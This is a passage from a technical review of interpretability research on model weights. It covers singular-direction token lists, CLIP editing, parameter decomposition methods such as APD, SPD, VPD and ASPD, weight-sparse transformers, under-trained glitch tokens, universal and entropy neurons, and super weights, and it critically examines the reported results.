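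This is good evidence that the token lists identify real effects, though only under favourable conditions, because each feature was tested when it was most active. Liu and Deng also compared absolute changes, which don't show whether removing a feature made its top token less likely, as the reading predicts. They ran similar tests on the features that seemed to direct attention, comparing how much the attention pattern changed when they removed each feature and when they removed a matched one. For features that concentrate their attention on a few others, the median ratio was at least 43 in each set of tests. For features that attract attention, it was between 9 and 37.

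### How the effect depends on depth

Token lists become more accurate towards the end of a model. Manvi and Tajreen added singular directions to Gemma-2-2B's residual stream after different layers and measured how every token's logit changed. They compared these changes with the scores predicted by the unembedding matrix, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

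| Layers | MLP output directions | Attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The high values in the last layer are unsurprising, because little happens between that layer and the output. In the first six layers, the token lists of MLP directions predicted almost nothing about their effect on the output. Later layers evidently transform what these directions write, so a coherent token list doesn't explain what an early-layer direction does.

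Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 matrices they examined passed their full set of tests, but this result is much weaker evidence than the correlations. Their program tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best one that passed. The steering test required a correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap between the top tokens, and it didn't count in the first six layers.

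### Editing CLIP

A correct reading should also help to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats. A classifier that relies on the background makes many mistakes on these pictures. A language model used descriptions of CLIP's singular vectors to pick out those related to backgrounds, and the researchers set the corresponding singular values to zero.

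| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that removing just any singular values would not have helped. The descriptions therefore identified vectors that affect how CLIP uses backgrounds. Working with single vectors was only slightly better than removing whole heads, and the comparison has no measure of spread.

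In another experiment, Gentile and colleagues strengthened vectors related to a classification task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random changes lowered it slightly.

They also tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material by suppressing vectors whose descriptions matched such material. Given an unsafe text query, the model was meant to return the matching safe image, which appeared in its top ten results 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% afterwards. For unsafe image queries, the rate of finding the matching safe text rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, but it started from a different version of CLIP, so the comparison is only approximate. The edit may have failed because the descriptions were wrong, or because the model also represents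 this material in its MLP layers, which the method doesn't cover. Removing the same vectors and measuring how well CLIP still recognises violent images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

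## Splitting weights into components when features share units

In superposition, several features share the same units but usually remain distinguishable because few are present at once. To separate them, an analyst has to split a weight matrix into more components than it has rows, which SVD can't do.

### Three features in two units

A toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 passes its input through a small hidden layer and tries to rebuild it. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strength of each feature. Suppose there are three features and two hidden units, b is zero, and W is as follows:

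| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the two units are 1 and 0. Multiplying these by Wᵀ gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output matches the input. The same happens with feature 2 or feature 3 alone. But if features 1 and 2 are both present, the output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each loses half its strength. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

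Neither row of W describes a single feature, since unit 1 responds to all three and unit 2 to two of them. SVD doesn't separate the features either. Both singular values are 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the space of hidden units are an equally valid answer, including the pair that gives back the rows of W. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) points out that neither SVD nor non-negative matrix factorisation can recover the features of such a model, because they find at most as many components as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

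The columns separate the features only because each input to this toy model is a single feature. In a deeper layer, the inputs come from units that share features, so the columns are also mixed.

One can instead write W as the sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. When only one feature is present, the matrix for that feature alone produces the correct output. Splitting W into its two rows also gives matrices that add up to W, but features 2 and 3 then need both. Over the three single-feature inputs, the split by rows needs 1.67 matrices on average and the split by columns needs one. Parameter decomposition uses this difference to search for unknown features.

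### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It writes all the weights of a network, θ, as a sum of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

| Loss | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Mean squared difference between θ and ΣP | Components that add up to the original weights |
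| Minimality | D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ)) | Few components needed for each input |
| Simplicity | Σ λᵖ, with p between 0 and 1 | Components of low rank that span few layers |

In the minimality loss, f(x; θ) is the original network's output on input x, and D measures how far another output is from it. The weights κ are the sum of the k components that matter most for that input. APD chooses these components by computing attributions, which use the gradient of the output to estimate each component's effect.

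In the simplicity loss, λ stands for the singular values of the components in use. With p = 0.5, a component with one singular value of 1 has a loss of 1, while a component with two singular values of 0.5 has a loss of 1.41. Training therefore tends to concentrate a component's strength in one direction.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the correct decomposition. In toy models with 5 features in 2 units and 40 features in 10 units, the best-matching component for each feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 and 0.996 to the correct column, but the components' norms averaged only 89% and 94% of the correct ones.

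A harder test used a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a component for each function, even though each function used several neurons and each neuron served several functions. When the researchers removed half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. Removing the components for the active inputs made the output much worse. Some components also partly handled a second input, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

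### Random masks instead of attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three problems with APD. Every component takes as much memory as the original network. The method finds the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

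Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors, V for the direction it reads and U for the direction it writes. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, the two vectors together contain 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in the matrix. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so superposition isn't a barrier. Subcomponents that work together have to be grouped afterwards.

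SPD replaces the attributions with small networks trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for each input, a number g between 0 and 1. It multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so the subcomponent stays intact at g = 1 and can shrink by any amount at g = 0. Training penalises changes in the network's output under these random masks, and a separate penalty pushes g towards 0 for as many subcomponents as possible. A faithfulness loss still makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

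On the two superposition models, SPD's subcomponents matched the correct ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and norms within about 1%. SPD also succeeded on a version with an extra 2×2 identity matrix in the middle, where APD had failed. It found five subcomponents in the first matrix, one for each feature, and two in the identity matrix, because every feature passes through that matrix in the same way. The subcomponents therefore correspond to steps in the computation, which need not match features one to one.

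In the network with 100 functions, both methods split the matrix that feeds the 50 neurons into 100 parts. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, but SPD left it as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poorly chosen k caused APD to split the output matrix incorrectly. They had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this matrix didn't test the methods against a known answer. When they set the penalty on g too high, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one part per feature, but the network's output became less accurate. Even in a toy model, how finely these methods divide a matrix can depend on their settings.

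### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a gradient-based search for the most damaging masks, because random masks may miss the worst combinations among thousands of subcomponents. For example, if one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both matter.

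VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one subcomponent. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one function when its input pointed along V and another when the input pointed the opposite way.

The decomposition divided the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The selected subcomponents evidently omit much of what the model learned.

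The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for harmful masks. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the result means that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents isn't safe.

Another test is whether two runs with different random seeds produce the same subcomponents. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites average best-match cosine similarities between two such VPD runs of 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.51 for the V vectors. These are well above the similarity expected for random directions, which would be below 0.2, but most subcomponents lack a near-copy in the other run.

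Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and put the rest into one catch-all component per matrix. They applied this to CSS, the code that styles web pages, in the same four-layer model, and used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The resulting 1,638 subcomponents diverged from the original model by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested.

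They also studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these lines erased both completions and barely affected other text. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete each line with the other's abbreviation. This is strong evidence that the subcomponents store the associations, because training hadn't optimised them for swapping. But short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect world knowledge to be harder.

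### Tying components to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains components together with features of the model's activations. A sparse encoder reads the residual stream and detects which features are present. Each feature has its own rank-one component, which is active only when the feature is present.

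ASPD uses one loss to train the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's output and another to train the features to reproduce the residual stream. Measuring the error directly at the matrix gives a clearer training signal in deep models than VPD's approach, in which subcomponents are evaluated mainly by their effect on the model's final output.

The largest model in the tests was Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, but Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its matrices. They also tested one matrix each from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The comparison included VPD and a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate part of a model, which they reinterpreted as a form of parameter decomposition:

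| Model | Method | Intruder test | Meaning match | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ASPD | 0.68 | 1.02 | 3.1 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ASPD | 0.62 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| | Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| | VPD | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | ASPD | 0.57 | 0.61 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.9 |

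In the intruder test, a language model sees four passages that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. The meaning match compares the text that activates a component with the text that activates the output feature it most affects, and random pairs score 0. For edit precision, the researchers removed the components with the largest estimated effect on one output feature. The score measures how concentrated the resulting change was on that feature, relative to removing random components, which scores 1.

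ASPD was far better than VPD on all three measures, but its advantage over the transcoder was less consistent. The transcoder did about as well on the first two measures for Qwen and appeared to do better on the edits for Gemma. Much of ASPD's gain over VPD may therefore come from training on the matrix's own output, which the transcoder also does, but adding a loss on that output to VPD improved it only slightly.

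ASPD also drops the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement and VPD's masking loss had mixed or harmful effects. Its components account for what the matrix does on the training text, but not necessarily for the whole matrix.

A separate case study decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Some of these components matched several known steps in how the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing one query component and one key component from a head in layer 8 largely suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. This shows that ASPD can work on a whole small model, although the evidence for each step comes from selected examples.

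### Why these methods need data

All of these methods need input data, so they aren't analyses of weights alone. APD needs inputs to compute attributions, SPD and VPD need them to learn when a subcomponent matters, and Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens of text for each model in their comparison. An analyst can study the finished components without running more text, but the components still depend on the data used to find them.

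For example, if features 2 and 3 in the three-feature model always occurred together with equal strength, a decomposition would not need to separate them, even though W would be the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw a related problem when they decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two import lines. The components reproduced both completions, but removing them badly disrupted other text. A mechanism that no training example uses is even harder to find, because isolating it would not lower the losses.

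### Models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with most of its weights forced to be exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The near-zero filters in convolutional networks, by contrast, are a by-product of training.

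To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense (ordinary) models with similar prediction loss. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

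The restriction makes models less capable. At 99% sparsity, a model needs 100 times as many entries in its matrices to have the same number of non-zero weights as a dense one. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this drawback, because it compares models that had already reached a similar loss. Drori (2026) trained a model with a sparse core and a dense output layer, which loses less performance than a fully sparse model. But the title of Drori's post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, suggests that a readable circuit may not match what the full model does.

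### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to describe when each weight matters. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four small models, set one weight at a time to zero, and recorded where in a text the predictions changed most. They then gave a language model these places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and had it write up to 100 short Python functions to identify them. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

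A function's score comes from two tests. The first switches the weight off everywhere except where the function applies, and the second switches it off only where the function applies. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If keeping the weight only where the function applies gives a loss of 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the remaining places gives a loss of 2.008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, a function that always applies would pass without explaining anything.

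The researchers then tested the best function for each weight on text that the language model hadn't seen. For the strictest test, they used ten separate samples and required the average score to pass reliably:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
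| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of these results. The 15.0% and 9.6% figures are the safest to use because they come from the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but not the order of the four models.

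Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, because most of them are zero and a zero weight does nothing. This is true but not very informative, since in a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights raises the explained share only from 99% to 99.15%.

The descriptions can still reveal details that a unit's activations don't show. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine non-zero input weights have separate roles, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. For a weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98, while one that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some weights may lack a good description only because no short function of nearby tokens can express their role.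 Even a successful function predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes.

### Applying the results to ordinary models

The low pass rates for Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m suggest that single weights in ordinary models can't usually be explained this way. One reason is superposition, which spreads each mechanism over many weights. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, which also made the scores less reliable. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores reflected differences between weights, and the rest came from the choice of text sample.

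Gao and colleagues tried to connect an existing dense model to a sparse model trained alongside it, using "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Training optimises a mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. An analyst could then study a mechanism in the sparse model and translate it to the dense model. But two models can make the same predictions on ordinary text and compute them differently, so the analyst would have to test the translated mechanism in the dense model.

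Researchers could also apply the single-weight test to the components from a parameter decomposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use their method on ordinary models once there is a suitable way to divide up the weights. Running the test on VPD's 9,972 subcomponents, with random rank-one pieces of the same matrices as a control, would show how many subcomponents have a description that holds on new text.

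## Anomalous neurons, weights and token embeddings in language models

Most single weights in an ordinary language model have little effect on their own, but a few have an extreme effect. In Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, setting one particular weight to zero leaves the model unable to produce sensible text. Other anomalies result from a mistake made before training, such as embeddings for tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text. Outlier tests can flag both kinds, but researchers have had to run the models to distinguish defects from essential parts.

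### Embeddings of under-trained tokens

Every token has an input embedding, which represents it in the input text, and an output embedding, which is its column of the unembedding matrix. Some models use the same vector for both. If a token hardly ever occurs in training, a model can give false or garbled answers to prompts that contain it. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

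Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the embeddings of 24 open models for such tokens. A token that never occurs is never the right answer, so every training step pushes its output embedding away from the model's average output vector. The output embeddings of all unused tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the output embeddings of a few tokens that they knew to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector u. For a token with output embedding e, the indicator is the cosine distance

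C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A low value is suspicious. For example, if u is (3, 4), the embedding (4, 3) has a cosine distance of 0.04 from u, and the embedding (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

For models with separate input embeddings, they used a simpler indicator, the norm of the input embedding. Apart from weight decay, training changes this vector only when the token appears in the text. An unused token's vector therefore stays small, as it started, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. Whether the indicator works depends on how the model was trained. The first version of OLMo, an open model with public training data, had no weight decay on its embeddings, so input norms did not reveal its unused tokens.

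Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts designed to make the model repeat a given token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. In a later version of OLMo, 175 of 993 candidates met this criterion. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 met it, so the top 2% contained 92% of the under-trained tokens. A random set of 993 tokens would contain about four. The indicators also correlated with how often each token had occurred in the training data, even among common tokens.

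### Causes in the tokenizer

Under-trained tokens usually result from a mismatch between the model's training data and the text used to build its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. All 24 models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with very short tokens and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones that often occur together. A string can become a token by appearing many times in one document. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to a single file that repeated a long run of placeholder Latin. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as GPT-2's "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan".

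Models that share a tokenizer show the effect of the mismatch:

| Model | Source of tokenizer | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training data | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |

In both groups, the models that used another model's tokenizer had more under-trained tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

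Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Individual models varied more widely, from 0.5% of candidates in Jamba to 83% in one version of Qwen1.5. The researchers tested 2% of every vocabulary regardless of how many under-trained tokens it contained, so these shares don't measure the indicator's accuracy.

The prompts can also give misleading results. Jamba was extremely unlikely to repeat the marker that opens a text, although the indicators correctly showed that the marker had appeared in training. A model has no reason to learn to produce this marker because it appears only in inputs. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although the two models share a vocabulary. Part of that difference may reflect how well each model copies unfamiliar tokens, not how often it had seen them. The counts describe models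 from 2024 and earlier, and every new combination of tokenizer and training data needs its own check.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

An unusual neuron could be an accident of one training run. If it appears again in models trained from different random starting values, it is more likely to have a function. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seeds.

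Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, Gurnee and colleagues matched them across models by their activations. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five models and, for each neuron, found the neuron in each of the other four models that correlated most strongly with it. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

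In one of the models, about 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Gurnee and colleagues say that the threshold has no principled basis, so these percentages depend on the cutoff they chose.

They then compared the weights of universal neurons with those of other neurons in the same layer. Universal neurons tended to have large incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, which suggests that these neurons are useful. Weight norms are also more meaningful in GPT-2 than in a ReLU network, because with GPT-2's smoother activation function, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights can't be exactly offset by scaling down its outgoing weights. Universal neurons also tended to have large negative input biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input closely matches its incoming weights. Most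 universal neurons responded to something recognisable, such as a particular word, a letter of the alphabet or medical text.

### Kurtosis and the effect on the vocabulary

Projecting a neuron's outgoing weights onto the vocabulary gives its direct effect on every token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues summarised the shape of this distribution by its kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For values x with mean μ,

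kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises the logits of 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, the kurtosis of its effects is 98. If it raises half the logits and lowers the other half by the same amount, the kurtosis is 1. Doubling all of a neuron's effects doesn't change their kurtosis, so kurtosis measures how selective the neuron is, regardless of its strength. Skew shows whether the few affected tokens become more or less likely.

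| Neuron | Distribution of effects | Example from GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are probably years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest |

Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of these groups. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the model, and suppression neurons became much more common in the last layers. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern.

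Kurtosis describes what a neuron does when it is active, but not which inputs activate it. Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and so moderate the prediction. An analyst who saw only the weights might have guessed that they respond when the token is out of place.

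*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training and found that they appear early and mostly remain universal, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions, which supports the idea that universal neurons matter. The paper also reports that doing the same to the non-universal neurons had very little effect. This is hard to accept if it means zeroing them all together, since by Gurnee and colleagues' count they make up more than 95% of the neurons.

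### Neurons that regulate confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also inspected the neurons with the largest weights. Most of them just responded to the marker at the start of a text. The neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights was in the final layer of GPT-2 medium, where a neuron can affect only the output, yet its effects on the logits varied less than those of any other neuron in the model. It appeared to do almost nothing, even though its large weights incurred a considerable weight decay penalty during training.

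The neuron works through layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 0), the unembedding matrix ignores the second number, and normalisation only divides the vector by its length. The first number becomes 1. If a neuron adds (0, 4), the vector becomes (3, 4), with length 5, and the first number becomes 0.6 after normalisation. All the logits therefore shrink by 40%. With two possible tokens whose logits were 4 and 0, the probability of the more likely one falls from 98% to 92%. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less confident. This means the prediction has higher entropy, so Gurnee and colleagues called the neuron an entropy neuron.

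In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in GPT-2 small. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the experiment while holding the normalisation scale at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. These neurons therefore act largely through the normalisation step, which a list of the tokens they promote leaves out.

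The weights also show why the direct effect is so small. Stolfo and colleagues applied SVD to GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix and found that about a dozen of its 768 singular values were close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along the corresponding directions, which the matrix maps to nearly zero. The share of a neuron's outgoing norm that lies in these directions can be computed from the weights alone. For the 12 directions used in GPT-2 small, a random vector would have a share of about 0.13. Neurons with the highest shares also depended most on the normalisation step.

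Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B and reported broadly consistent results for Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, though the effects varied. In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong. It was especially active in repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. When the researchers kept its activation from rising during repetition, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

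They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. One neuron in Pythia-410M moves predictions towards these frequencies, but its weights can be misleading on their own because they make common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, which suggests the opposite effect. The neuron has this effect because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

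### Super weights

Single weights can be even more important than these neurons. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found between one and six weights in each of several models that have an enormous effect when removed. In Llama-7B there is only one. The researchers compared its removal with that of the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight:

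| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards very common tokens. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the altered model's top prediction is "the", at 9%.

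Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, because a weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies. All the super weights are in down-projection matrices, usually in early layers. In these models, each MLP layer multiplies its input by two matrices, called gate and up, applies an activation function to the gate result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. The down-projection matrix W then maps this product, x, to the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. Output j is the sum of Wⱼₖxₖ over all k. If two of the weights for an output are 3 and 1.5, and they multiply entries of 0.5 and 400, the larger weight contributes 1.5 to the output and the smaller one contributes 600.

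The value of 400 comes from the embeddings, all the earlier layers and the gate's activation function. It isn't in the weight matrix, so finding it requires running an input through the model (a forward pass). Yu and colleagues record the largest input and output of every down-projection and look for a layer where both spike. The input spike's position gives k, and the output spike's position gives j. They then set the weight connecting input k to output j to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have largely gone.

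They describe this method as data-free, although it does need a prompt. That is a small requirement, since the spikes recur across different texts. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every passage, and the next most frequent did so in only 63%.

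### The link to massive activations

The output spikes were already known from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a few entries of the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. These large values barely depend on the text, so they act like a bias, and they draw attention towards the tokens where they occur. In Llama 2 7B they appear in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

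The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B writes to channel 2533, one of the same two channels. In Llama-7B, they found that setting the super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%, so the weight largely causes it. Once the activation appears, it persists in the residual stream through the rest of the model.

Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight but restored the massive activation. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. The accuracy recovery may be overstated. On two of the seven tasks, the reported score matches the original model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model with such high perplexity and may be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is only 31%. The super weight evidently has effects beyond the massive activation, perhaps because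 it also changes the same channel at every other token.

The down-projection produces the final spike, but earlier weights determine when it occurs. *House of Cards* (2024) traced massive activations to the product inside an early MLP layer and linked them to that layer's gate and up matrices. In Mistral-7B, the spike normally appears at the first full stop, but it appears at the start if the text begins with the beginning-of-sequence token.

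Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that one channel in the input to such a layer acts as a switch, triggering a massive activation when its value is extreme enough. This fits the layer's design, because the outputs of the gate and up matrices both grow in proportion to a large input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples their product. In the limit, the layer's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection, which already have the shape of the massive activation.

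This description involves whole columns instead of single entries. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang et al. (2025) approximate a layer by a matrix and find that tokens acquire very large norms when they point along the input direction with the largest singular value. These accounts may describe the same mechanism at different scales, in which case a super weight would be the largest entry of an unusual column or direction.

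### Super weights in newer models

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment in ten models. In five they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In the other five they removed the two largest down-projection weights:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 | 42,024 |
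| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Removing the largest weights from two other Llama models also had no measurable effect. The original finding therefore holds for all five models with published positions. Subramanian and colleagues never searched the other five models for activation spikes, so they may have removed the wrong weights. Their experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the effect of removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs". They did show that size is a poor guide to which weights matter. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and removing them has no effect.

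They also tried to fine-tune OLMo-1B by training only its largest weights. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights instead raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this control only once. They call the trained weights super weights, but they selected up to 8,192 of them by size. The result therefore applies to large weights in general and is weak evidence about the few that Yu and colleagues identified.

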